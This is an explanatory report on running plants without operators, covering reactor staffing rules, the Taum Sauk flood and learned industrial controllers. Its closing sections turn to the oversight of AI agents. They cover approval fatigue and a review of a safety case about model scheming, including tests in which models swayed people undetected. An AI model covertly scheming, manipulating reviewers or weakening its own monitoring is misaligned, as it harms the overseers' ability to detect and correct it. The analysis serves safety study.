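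The SES-10 would have divided the operator's job between two groups. Staff at the heating plant would have checked the reactor occasionally and answered a pager if something went wrong. They could shut it down but not start it. Trained nuclear operators at a remote station would have diagnosed faults and travelled to the site for refuelling and repairs. Neither group would have had to respond at once, because after a shutdown the pool generally allowed days before anyone had to do more. AECL's engineers listed every duty of a power reactor's operators and asked which the machine could take over and which people could do from a distance. Snell stresses that they did not start with a smaller staff and then look for a design to justify it.

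The regulator was willing to consider the scheme but first raised ten issues. It was particularly concerned about what would happen if a single control rod came out quickly, and AECL redesigned the core so that each rod held much less reactivity. The regulator then accepted the operating plan as a basis for further work. AECL built a 2-megawatt demonstration reactor, but no SES-10 went into service. The Royal Military College of Canada attributes this partly to public opposition. The scheme therefore shows what a regulator might accept, but it provides no experience of running a 10-megawatt reactor that way.

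CNSC staff quote an IAEA definition under which a reactor is inherently safe only if its design eliminates every inherent hazard, including decay heat and excess reactivity. At practical power-reactor sizes, the IAEA says, "this appears to be impossible". Designers of large reactors can use passive cooling to gain time (72 hours in the AP1000), but they still need equipment that shuts the reactor down and starts the cooling.

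### Taum Sauk

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when electricity is cheap and releases it through turbines when electricity is expensive. In 2005, a rock embankment topped with a concrete wall enclosed the reservoir. No stream flowed into it, so only the pumps could fill it, and it had no spillway. Operators ran the plant remotely, and the pumps stopped automatically when sensors showed that the reservoir was full.

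Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps kept running after the reservoir was full. Water poured over the wall and washed away the rock beneath it, and the side of the reservoir gave way. More than a billion gallons ran down the mountain in less than half an hour. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent and swept away his family of five, who all survived. The park's campground, also in the flood's path, was nearly empty because it was winter.

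Investigators for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses such plants, traced the overflow to the water-level sensors. The sensors sat in pipes fastened to the reservoir's lining and measured the pressure of the water above them. The fastenings came loose, and the pipes bent upwards and lifted the sensors. The sensors then had less water above them, but the control system still calculated the level from their original position, so the displayed level was too low.

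Two backup probes should have stopped the pumps, but they were higher than the lowest part of the wall, so water could escape without reaching them. The control program also acted only when both probes were wet, so a fault in either could prevent the shutdown. The backup was separate from the main sensors, as good practice requires, but nobody had made sure it would work at the level where the water would spill.

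An operator in a control room on the site would have seen the same false level as the operators far away. A guard on the reservoir wall might have noticed the water in the dark and telephoned, perhaps with only minutes to spare, but a camera and a light might have done as much. An alert operator could also have compared how long the pumps had run with how far the level had risen, but a computer can make that comparison every minute.

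Staff at the plant had seen the problem eighty days before the collapse. On 25 September they saw water going over the wall and attributed it to waves in a high wind. Soon afterwards they found that the sensor pipes had come loose. The company adjusted the reading, lowered the maximum water level by about two feet and postponed the repair until a planned shutdown. A permanent watcher would probably just have sent managers another report like the ones they already had.

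Better independent protection would have been more useful. Probes mounted below the lowest point of the wall, with either one able to stop the pumps, would have prevented the flood even though the main sensors had come loose. A spillway would have been better still, because it works passively, whatever the cause of the overfilling. The owner rebuilt the reservoir in concrete with an overflow channel, and it returned to service in 2010. In principle, the plant could also have been protected inherently by keeping too little water in the system for the pumps to overfill the upper reservoir, just as SLOWPOKE-2 has too little reactivity to damage itself. That would be hard to guarantee at Taum Sauk, because a river feeds the lower reservoir.

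### What the successes share

The successful plants have a hazard that is small or limits itself, or at least one that the equipment can quickly cut off. They have a safe state within reach, protection that doesn't depend on the normal controls, and people who come to check on a schedule. But they have these things in different proportions:

| Plant | What limits the hazard | Safe state | Independent protection | Human checks |
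|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas or oil boiler | Closing the fuel valve stops the heat | Burner off and locked out | Two low-water limiters, a pressure limiter and a safety valve | Every 24 or 72 hours |
| Hydroelectric turbine | A valve or gate can cut off the water | Stopped, with the river passing safely | Overspeed switch and protective relays | Visits by a maintenance crew |
| SLOWPOKE-2 | Heating limits the power | Shut down in a large pool | Hardly needed | At least every 24 hours |
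| Taum Sauk in 2005 | Nothing, while the pumps ran | Pumps off | Probes set too high | Staff found the fault, but the pumps kept running |

SLOWPOKE-2 needs very little independent protection because its hazard is so well contained. A boiler holds enough energy to kill people, so its limiters must be independent and tested often. Taum Sauk's safe state was as simple as any in the table, with the pumps switched off, but the plant had no device that would reliably switch them off.

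Participants at the IAEA meeting where Snell presented his paper drew up a similar list for small power reactors without licensed operators on site. They asked for a grace period of days, automatic safety functions, automatic or remote testing of the safety systems, and a way to shut the reactor down both locally and remotely. They still assumed that most sites would have someone present for security and conventional maintenance, with the authority to stop the reactor. For truly remote sites, where an accident could not harm the public, they were willing to accept having nobody there.

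These plants all still need people. Their owners have replaced watching, which people do badly, with testing and inspection, which keep a person busy and produce a definite result. But that result must determine whether the equipment can run. When a boiler's low-water limiter trips, the burner stays off until someone has dealt with the cause. A similar rule at Taum Sauk would have kept the pumps off from the day the staff found the loose pipes until someone refastened them.

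## Licensing reactors that do not depend on operators

Until 2026, US law had no rules for power reactors like the European ones for boilers. It required every running power reactor to have a licensed operator at the controls, whatever its design, unless the NRC granted an exemption. Under a new set of rules called Part 53, the NRC can decide whether a plant's safety depends on its operators and adjust the staffing requirements to match.

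### A licensed operator at the controls

The older requirement is in section 50.54 of the NRC's regulations, which still governs the existing US power reactors. Five of its paragraphs concern operators:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (i) | Only licensed operators may work the reactor's controls |
| (j) | Anyone using other equipment that affects the reactor's power needs the consent of the operator at the controls |
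| (k) | A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating |
| (l) | The people who direct the operators must hold a senior operator's licence |
| (m) | A senior operator must be on site or on call, and power reactors need a minimum crew on every shift |

A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. One senior operator must be in the control room, and another licensed person must be at the controls. The NRC introduced these minimum crews in 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident.

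The minimum depends on how many reactors and control rooms a site has, not on how much the reactors need their operators. A reactor that could cool itself for a month would need the same four people as the Westinghouse plant, whose crew has to isolate a broken steam generator tube by hand. Its owner could apply for an exemption but would have to argue the case from scratch. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions in general "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

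In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. The NRC announced the resulting rule, Part 53, on 25 March 2026 (Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*), and it took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Part 53 is optional, so a developer can still apply under the older rules and either accept section 50.54 or seek an exemption from it.

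### Five criteria for a self-reliant plant

Part 53 keeps individually licensed operators for plants that need them. A self-reliant-mitigation facility follows a different set of staffing rules. The NRC decides whether a plant belongs to this class when it approves the plant's operating licence, using five criteria in section 53.800(a) of the eCFR:

| | What the applicant must show | A plant that would fail |
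|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant meets the safety criteria for accidents without credited human action to limit them | The crew must isolate a broken steam generator tube |
| 2 | A systematic study of the risks gives acceptable results without such action | A rare double failure is harmless only if someone opens a third valve |
| 3 | No function needed for safety relies on credited human action | The designer has given an operator the job of starting the emergency cooling |
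| 4 | Credible human errors cannot disable the safety features, and equipment failures do not credibly require anyone to work them by hand | Pressing the wrong buttons shuts off the backup feedwater |
| 5 | Adequate defence in depth needs no important human action | The plant has enough layers only if the operator counts as one |

The criteria overlap because each one covers something another misses. For the first, engineers analyse a limited set of accidents under pessimistic assumptions. A plant could pass that analysis and still rely on its crew in a rarer combination of failures. The second criterion covers those combinations, usually through a probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts list the ways the plant could fail and estimate how often each would happen.

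An analyst can check for hidden reliance on operators by assuming that they always fail to act. To take invented figures, suppose a double failure occurs once in 10,000 years and an operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 100. The calculated accident rate is one in a million years with the operator and one in 10,000 years without. If the limit were one in 100,000 years, the plant would be acceptable with an operator but could not count as self-reliant.

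This check does not cover the harm that people do by acting. The fourth criterion does, and it is probably the hardest to meet. It covers errors of omission, such as leaving the emergency feedwater valves shut at Three Mile Island, and errors of commission, such as pressing the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse. A designer can meet it by relying on the reactor's inherent properties or by adding engineered protection against human mistakes, such as an interlock that keeps a needed valve open.

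For the third criterion, the applicant must produce a function allocation so that the NRC can see whether any safety function is assigned to a person. This is stricter than Fitts's approach, because the owner may not rely on a person for a safety function even if the person would do it well.

Under all five criteria, operators may still shut the reactor down early or repair a pump, as long as the safety case does not depend on their help. The criteria cover only safety, so a self-reliant plant need not be autonomous in the rest of its operation. It could stop at the first minor fault and stay shut down for a week until a technician arrives.

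The criteria do not specify a grace period either. The AP1000 is designed to cool itself for 72 hours, after which someone must pump water to its roof tank. Whether it counts as self-reliant depends on how much of an accident the analysis must cover, and on whether refilling the tank on the fourth day counts as limiting the accident. The question would not arise for a microreactor that loses its decay heat through its walls, because it would have no tank to refill.

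Deciding what is "credible" also takes a good deal of judgement. Before 1985, an engineer might not have thought it credible that an operator would mistakenly signal broken steam pipes at both steam generators. Perkins Coie's lawyers point out that the first applicants will have to prove their case through their own analyses, without precedents to follow.

### The operators who remain

Self-reliant plants will still have operators. Federal law requires anyone who works a reactor's controls to hold a licence, and the NRC could not abolish that requirement. Instead, the agency created a general licence that covers everyone in a defined class of jobs without individual applications. People who work under it are called "generally licensed reactor operators".

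In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) borrows the general licence and describes in detail how it would work. At plants that depend on their operators, the NRC would continue to evaluate each person:

| Under the proposed Part 57 | Individually licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
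|---|---|---|
| Training programme | The NRC approves it | The NRC inspects it but does not approve it beforehand |
| Examination | The NRC approves the method and decides whether to license the person | The NRC approves the method; the owner examines the person |
| Medical examination | Required | Not required |
| When the licence ends | When the individual licence expires or the NRC revokes it | When the person leaves a job that might involve the controls; the NRC can also bar someone |

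The NRC has carried the idea far enough that it sets no medical requirement for operators at self-reliant plants. Individually licensed operators need a doctor's examination because an operator who collapsed might leave an important action undone. At a self-reliant plant, an operator's collapse would not affect the safety case.

Generally licensed operators would still adjust the reactor's power by hand when necessary and take continuing training and examinations. The owner would need a programme to keep them proficient and to retrain anyone who had been away from the job too long. Training would not require a full copy of the control room, and operators might practise on the reactor itself. Someone would still have to learn of significant events, because the owner would have to report them to the NRC immediately.

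The NRC recognises that at some of these plants, very long periods may pass without anyone needing to move the controls by hand. A person would keep the general licence as long as the job might someday require it, so someone could be licensed for years without having controlled the reactor outside training. Bainbridge complained about this situation, but here the plant's safety case no longer depends on the operator's skill. The owner may still need that skill to restart the reactor or deal with an unforeseen fault.

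According to Perkins Coie, Part 53 also gives owners of self-reliant plants more freedom to decide how many staff they have, what kind, and where they work. This makes it easier to propose remote operation, but the applicant still has to show that its arrangement works.

### What a crew costs

Microreactor developers care about these rules because a crew costs about the same whether the reactor is large or small. Covering one position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Filling the four licensed positions required on each shift therefore takes about 20 employees.

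If each costs $200,000 a year and the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, the cost of operators looks like this:

| Plant | Operators employed per reactor | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts, four people per shift | 20 | $0.50 |
| 5 megawatts, four people per shift | 20 | $101 |
| 5 megawatts, one person per shift | 5 | $25 |
| 5 megawatts, one remote person for ten reactors | 0.5 | $2.50 |

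The salary is an assumption, but the ratios do not depend on it. A full crew adds 200 times as much to the price of the microreactor's electricity as to the large plant's. Wholesale electricity in the United States usually sells for tens of dollars per megawatt-hour, so a microreactor with a full crew would lose money selling to the grid, even before fuel costs. It might be competitive at a remote mine that burns expensive diesel.

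Designers often aim for fewer than 1.5 employees per megawatt, including maintenance and security staff. For a five-megawatt reactor, that means at most seven people, and staffing a single post around the clock takes five of them. Large American plants employ 500 to 1,000 people each, but they generate enough power to meet the target already.

A microreactor would run steadily nearly all the time, so most of its labour cost would come from routine watching, readings and inspections. A designer who wants the reactor to be profitable should automate those jobs first, with extra sensors and software that predicts when parts will wear out. Automating the response to rare faults would save very little in wages, but the NRC's criteria concern those faults, so the designer must also deal with them to get a licence.

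Operating reactors as a fleet might help with skill loss by giving each operator more practice. If each reactor needs a person's attention six times a year, five operators who share one reactor each handle about one such event a year. If the same five watch ten reactors from one room, each handles about 12. But a storm or software fault could affect several reactors at once and flood one operator with alarms, as happened at Milford Haven. Ten reactors per person is only an assumption, and designers will need experiments to determine how many one person can monitor.

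### Controlling a reactor from another state

In July 2026 researchers adjusted the power of Purdue University's PUR-1 research reactor in Indiana from Idaho. The test used computers at Idaho National Laboratory and a cloud service in Virginia, according to the laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it the first such demonstration in the United States.

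The researchers automated one task, reducing small fluctuations in the reactor's power. Software calculated how far to move an auxiliary control rod and sent the instructions to Indiana. They began with an ordinary feedback loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error, running inside a simulation of the reactor.

The laboratory reports that nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments. A licensed operator was presumably present, since US research reactors normally run with one at the controls. The reactor's own safety systems kept overriding control throughout. Chris Ritter, who directs AI research at the laboratory, said they "always have the final say".

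The test shows that a control loop can work in real time across three sites. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* explains that a single distant control centre is expected to operate many of the new reactors, so they will need digital communication. Engineers can use PUR-1 to test these links and the cyberattack protection they require at very little risk.

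The work at PUR-1 is weak evidence that a power reactor could do without operators. Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University* gives the reactor's licensed steady power as 10 kilowatts, half that of SLOWPOKE-2. Even at 6 percent of full power, its decay heat just after a shutdown would be 600 watts, less than an electric kettle uses. The researchers report correcting small fluctuations during steady operation, but the hard cases for a remote reactor include a broken communications link, a false sensor reading and a pipe break.

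### What the NRC has not settled

The NRC approved Part 53 before it had finished working out how to review plants of this kind. NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026) lists two letters on human factors, meaning how equipment and procedures suit the people who use them. RIL 2026-01, on remote operations, appeared on 13 April and gives a technical basis and recommendations for guidance. RIL 2026-02, on autonomous operations, appeared on 1 May, two days after Part 53 took effect. Going by its subtitle, it only describes the topic and assesses what technical basis is needed.

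Researchers studying remote operation can build on what they know about control rooms, because the operator does a familiar job from a new location. For autonomous operation, they first have to establish which jobs are left for people.

As of July 2025, the NRC staff planned to finish long-term guidance on both kinds of operation in summer 2027. They also planned interim guidance applying the self-reliance criteria to developers who use the older licensing rules, including those who request exemptions. A developer might therefore get similar treatment without using Part 53, but would still have to justify the exemption.

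Part 57 leaves the same subject open. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (Beveridge & Diamond) reports that the NRC asked specifically for comments on remote and autonomous operations. A presidential order required the final rule by 23 November 2026. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule, on reusing government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order.

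The NRC also proposed a much larger overhaul on 1 July 2026, with 17 groups of changes in 553 pages. It covers areas including construction, siting, emergency planning and the length of licences. None of the measures that POWER Magazine describes would change who must be at the controls. The proposal also leaves out Part 55, which governs operators' licences. The chairman hoped to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year.

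### Objections to leaving the site empty

The NRC (2026) received 152 submissions containing 915 comments while writing Part 53, and its replies on staffing, training and human factors fill about 30 pages. At least 55 of the submissions came from two people, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of how widely the public objected.

Part 53 addresses the general objection about losing a diverse safeguard partly by keeping an operator who can intervene. But at a remote plant that operator may be hundreds of miles away and unable to hear a failing pump, which makes them a weaker safeguard than an operator on site.

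Cyberattack is a harder problem for remote plants because their control signals travel over a network. The self-reliance criteria cover mistakes and equipment failures but do not mention deliberate attacks. Part 53 deals with attacks separately, by requiring protection graded by how much harm they could do. A designer can reduce that harm by keeping the protection system off the network and by having the plant accept only one outside command, an order to shut down. An attacker who got in could then stop the reactor but not make it dangerous.

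Stopping a reactor may still do serious damage. If 50 identical reactors accept the same shutdown signal, one successful attack could cut power to 50 towns at once. Requiring someone to visit each site before a restart is a sensible precaution against remote tampering, but it would make the outage longer.

A lost connection raises a similar conflict between safety and supply. The simplest response is to shut the reactor down as soon as the link fails. Suppose that happens four times a year at a remote mine, and a technician needs two days to arrive and restart the reactor. The mine then loses eight days of power a year, even if the link is down for only a minute each time. Letting the reactor run for an hour without a link would avoid most of these shutdowns. Nobody could supervise it during that hour, which is another reason a remote reactor should be able to stay safe without an operator.

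If the reactor stopped transmitting, the owner would still not know whether it was running normally or on fire. A second, independent link that reports only a few readings would usually be enough to tell, and it would cost little compared with a crew.

A plant that no longer needed operators would save little if it still had to employ everyone else. Existing American plants also have armed guards on site, and the traditional standard for fires is a brigade of five, according to the NRC staff. If its members had no other duties, staffing the brigade on every shift would take 25 employees, more than the number of licensed operators. Several developers have asked for smaller brigades.

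Part 53 lets an owner rely on police or other armed responders from outside the site. This can work if locks and walls hold intruders back until the responders arrive. If the police need 45 minutes and the barriers last 20, the plant has to withstand 25 minutes of deliberate damage without a harmful release. Passive cooling may not be enough, because someone with tools can break a pipe or block an air duct. A small inventory of radioactive material, or fuel that retains the material even when very hot, would help more.

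Emergency planning also scales with the potential harm. The July proposal would let any reactor applicant use the flexible planning requirements that the NRC currently reserves for small and unconventional reactors. For a reactor that could not endanger anyone beyond its fence, the plan might be little more than an agreement with the local fire service.

An agreement with off-site responders is least useful where they are far away. Remote mines and villages have the most to gain from a reactor without a resident crew, because staff and diesel are expensive there, but they also wait longest for police, firefighters and technicians. A reactor at such a site therefore needs a longer grace period than the same design would need beside a city.

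## Supervising artificial intelligence

The arguments about plant operators apply fairly well to artificial intelligence that runs industrial equipment, because the plant still has its trips, interlocks and safe states. They apply less well to AI agents, which are programs that write software or do other jobs for a user, because agents often work without any of these.

### From advising operators to moving the valves

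In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned some better practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the energy savings without the manual work.

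By 2018 the AI controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then picked the combination that would use the least energy within limits the operators had set. The data centre's control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a limit, the equipment switched to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the ordinary automatic rules at any time.

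DeepMind reported that the energy savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months. The engineers had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Having a person approve each action was a stopgap that lasted about two years. The local check took over the protective part of that job, while the operators continued to supervise and could still switch the AI off.

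Chemical plants followed in early 2022, when the control company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 days. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Rain or snow could suddenly upset the column. Conventional control software had never coped with this, so operators had been setting two important valves by hand.

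Yokogawa (2022) describes a gradual handover. The controller learned by trial and error on a simulator, and engineers compared its choices with past records and live readings. Veteran operators judged whether its instructions made sense. For a time, operators typed its valve settings into the control system, before engineers connected it directly. The plant kept its existing interlocks and emergency shutdown. The companies report that people then had little to do except monitor.

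In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a plant staff member recalls that operators telephoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. Bainbridge had predicted that a supervisor who cannot follow a computer's decisions would have trouble telling a clever move from a mistake. The operators have since become comfortable with the controller, and staff rate its reliability at 100 percent. But operators would become just as comfortable with a controller that rarely failed, and a 35-day trial is far too short to distinguish rare failures from none.

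A year later, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller, which has cut the column's steam use by 40 percent. The staff are not worried about failures because they can stop the AI and return to normal control. But normal control of those two valves relied on an operator's judgement. If operators no longer practise, they will become less able to take over each year, and the plant may eventually have to shut the column down when the AI fails.

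### What runs in plants in 2026

Direct control has since spread to larger equipment. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several learned controllers jointly run acid gas removal at Fadhili, a Saudi Arabian gas plant owned by the oil company Aramco. The process uses amine to strip corrosive gases from natural gas. Engineers introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electricity, and it needed much less manual intervention. In November 2026 Yokogawa (2026) began selling a version of its main control system with AI functions as standard, so learned control no longer requires a special project.

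These controllers mostly save energy and steady the process. Honeywell, an American control company, aims to automate the operator's remaining job. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes AI agents that detect abnormal conditions early and act on the operator's behalf to resolve them. Honeywell demonstrated the system live at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, but only as a proof of concept. The company expects each operator to cover a wider area, and less experienced operators to run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's.

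That could be a bad combination, because the person who has to catch the AI's mistakes would know less than today's operators and have more to watch. The plant might still become safer if the AI resolved enough faults by itself, but Honeywell's announcement gives no failure rates to judge this by.

Other new products only assist people. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* (2026) covers agents that, according to the manufacturer, help operators at power and water plants resolve problems faster. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* (2026) announces software that looks for unusual patterns in the readings of thousands of instruments before an ordinary alarm would sound. Nuclear plants have started with tasks less directly involved in controlling the plant. Pacific Gas and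 Electric announced in 2024 that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use an AI tool to search technical documents.

An assistant leaves the operator in charge, so a wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. But an operator under pressure may well act on it, particularly if the assistant is usually right. Assistants therefore need testing with crews, including on faults that the software misdiagnoses.

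### A layer that can refuse

In both Google's data centres and the Yokkaichi plant, a learned program acts only while simpler equipment can overrule it. The general form of this design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A learned controller runs the plant, with a simpler controller that engineers have verified as backup. A decision module monitors the plant's state and switches control to the backup before the plant can leave its safe range.

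The module has to act early enough for the reserve to succeed. Suppose a learned controller fills a tank that overflows at 100 centimetres. The level can rise by at most 0.5 centimetres a second, the module checks it every 10 seconds, and the reserve controller needs 20 seconds to close the inlet. In the worst case, the level keeps rising for 30 seconds after a check that found nothing wrong:

margin = 0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15 centimetres

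The module must therefore take over at 85 centimetres. Below that level, the learned controller can move the valve in any way, and nobody has to understand why. The design's main attraction is that engineers need to verify only the module and the reserve, which are simple.

The guarantee holds only if the designer's assumptions and the sensor readings are correct. If the inlet can deliver water twice as fast as the designer assumed, the tank overflows. A level sensor that has come loose, as at Taum Sauk, would give false readings to both the module and the learned controller unless the module had its own sensor. A large safety margin protects against some of these errors but leaves the learned controller less room to improve on the old one.

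Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, propose a stricter division of authority. Learned models suggest actions, explicit rules can block any action that breaks a hard limit, and a validated physical calculation determines the final decision. They reject using a model's own confidence as the check, because a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and its estimate of its own reliability fails in the same conditions as its decisions. DeepMind's system also discarded actions in which the AI had low confidence. On this reasoning, that filter was useful but could not replace the separate limits at the data centre.

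GURU's developers work for the company that built it. Their best evidence comes from aerodynamic simulation and satellite tracking, and they offer only an outline for reactors.

### Learned controllers for reactors

Most recent work on AI control of reactors has also not been tried on a real reactor. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model trained to choose control-rod movements that would bring a reactor to a target power. *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that forecasts temperatures around a cooling system so that a supervisory controller can plan ahead.

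| Work | What the AI did | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Chose rod movements to reach a target power | Simulation only |
| Almukhametov and colleagues | Forecast temperatures, without controlling anything | Simulation, then data from a heated test facility |
| Grosvenor and colleagues | Would propose actions for a microreactor, subject to refusal | Control scheme outlined, with no plant test |
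| The PUR-1 experiment | Corrected small fluctuations in power | A real research reactor of 10 kilowatts |

The language model brought the simulated reactor within 1 percent of the target in 6 percent of runs after training on 1,000 examples, and in 92 percent after training on 100,000. With the larger set, no run ended more than 10 percent off target. The test covered a single manoeuvre, without sensor faults or abnormal operation, and the researchers do not regard the model as a safety system by itself. The Westinghouse plant's ordinary rod control already follows changes in load automatically, so a better program for that task would still leave the crew to handle faults.

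The forecasting model may be more useful for such faults, although the researchers have not yet connected it to a controller. In simulated tests, it predicted temperatures at places without sensors with an average error of 0.9°C one minute ahead and 2.2°C five minutes ahead. An independent estimate like this could expose a false sensor reading, which licensed crews have found hard to recognise. The researchers adapted the model to the test facility with only 30 sequences of real data.

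### The people who oversee AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files, running code or making payments. The user often has to approve steps, and so does an operator's job as well as their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on Bainbridge to argue that in this arrangement "oversight degrades the overseer".

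AI agents need oversight because they can delete files, leak private data or spend money without permission. Nobody can test every sequence of actions beforehand, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so somebody has to judge their actions as they work. But agents produce plans, explanations and commands faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for approval, users stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as an account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it has passed its tests.

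Meanwhile the user does less of the underlying work and loses the skill needed to check it. A beginner may never acquire that skill.

Training can make the problem worse, because developers often use people's approval to improve their models. A tired user tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and if that approval counts as success in training, the next version will produce more of them. This does not happen in plants, because a pump does not adapt to which gauges its operator neglects.

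Mitchell and her co-authors reviewed existing research and did not follow overseers over months to measure a decline. Some of their evidence comes from other tasks, such as a study they call initial, which examined brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Their slogan also combines two effects. Overseers lose skill because the agent does the work, which would happen even if they never checked it, and they lose attention because of the checking itself. Practising the task without AI should help with lost skill, and fewer requests for approval should help with attention.

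The stopgap argument needs some changes to fit AI agents, because a plant operator usually has too little to do, while an agent's user may have too much. If an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, the checking takes almost seven hours. If one request in ten is wrong, a careful user finds 20 errors a day and has good reason to keep looking. If a better agent makes one error in 1,000 requests, the user has to read for about 33 hours to find one. Few people will do that, so they check the better agent less carefully.

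The claim that hard cases become rarer is less certain for AI agents than for plants. A power station does much the same job for decades, but people give an agent longer and riskier tasks as it improves. The number of serious errors may therefore stay the same even as the error rate per task falls.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents change faster than people can adjust. This second argument seems stronger, because people learn how far to trust a tool by seeing it fail, and a new version may fail differently.

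They propose giving the overseer fewer and better decisions. Developers can specify what an agent may do without approval, let software check anything that doesn't require judgement, and group related actions for a single review. Users can write down their own view before they see the agent's, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already been shown. This practice would also suit the new control-room assistants. Employers can rotate the work, have people practise without AI, and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. They can also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still reading what they approve.

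Such tests are a form of surveillance, because they record how carefully people check their work. Users may also dislike tools that make them think harder. Mitchell and her co-authors call for experiments to find out how well the measures work with agents. Until someone runs them, an employer cannot assume that a redesigned approval screen has restored effective oversight.

### A safety case that relied on people

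Developers also count on human oversight when they argue that a model is safe to use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Part of the argument ran as follows:

1. Ordinary company oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm.
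2. An AI under similar oversight would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans.
3. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show that much stealth.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is based on about four person-months of looking for weaknesses in the case. It disputes the claim about employees by citing two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

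They also doubt that an AI is enough like an employee. It works faster and on a larger scale, and can produce more than its reviewers can read. Copies of a model share the same faults, so thousands can go wrong together, which employees seldom do. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected in 35 to 56 percent of cases. And if AI helps write the software that monitors it, the monitoring is no longer independent, like an alarm that shares a sensor with the control loop.

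The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down. A nuclear inspector would ask for all of this before accepting a credited operator action.

Barrett and colleagues argue only that the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro fails to establish its conclusion. Their review does not show that the model was dangerous, and DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. Ordinary software caused both accidents, so they are poor evidence about scheming, but they do suggest that people cannot supervise fast software by reviewing what it has done. An automatic cap on orders would have helped Knight Capital more than another reviewer.

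### Where the comparison with plants fails

An automatic cap is a kind of trip, and trips are much harder to design for a general-purpose agent. A trip needs a measurable quantity and a limit. Pressure works well because too much of it is dangerous whatever the cause. No instrument measures whether an email is fraudulent or a change to a program is malicious. Developers can cap an agent's spending or block it from deleting files, but harm can also come from a series of permitted steps, such as reading a confidential document and later posting a summary. A second AI model can look for such patterns, but it may miss the same things as the first if the two are similar.

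Many agents also lack a safe state. Closing a boiler's fuel valve puts out the flame, but stopping an agent only prevents further actions. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one, and switching it off does not reverse a payment it has already made. Some jobs do have a safe state about as good as any plant's. For example, if an agent edits a copy of a program, the user can discard the copy.

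Plant designers can list the faults that matter, such as a stopped pump or a broken pipe, and decide for each one whether to rely on people. An AI agent's possible faults depend on what its user asks for and which tools it has, so no such list can be complete. Users therefore cannot train for the faults they will meet, and the developer cannot show that the agent would handle those faults without the users' help.

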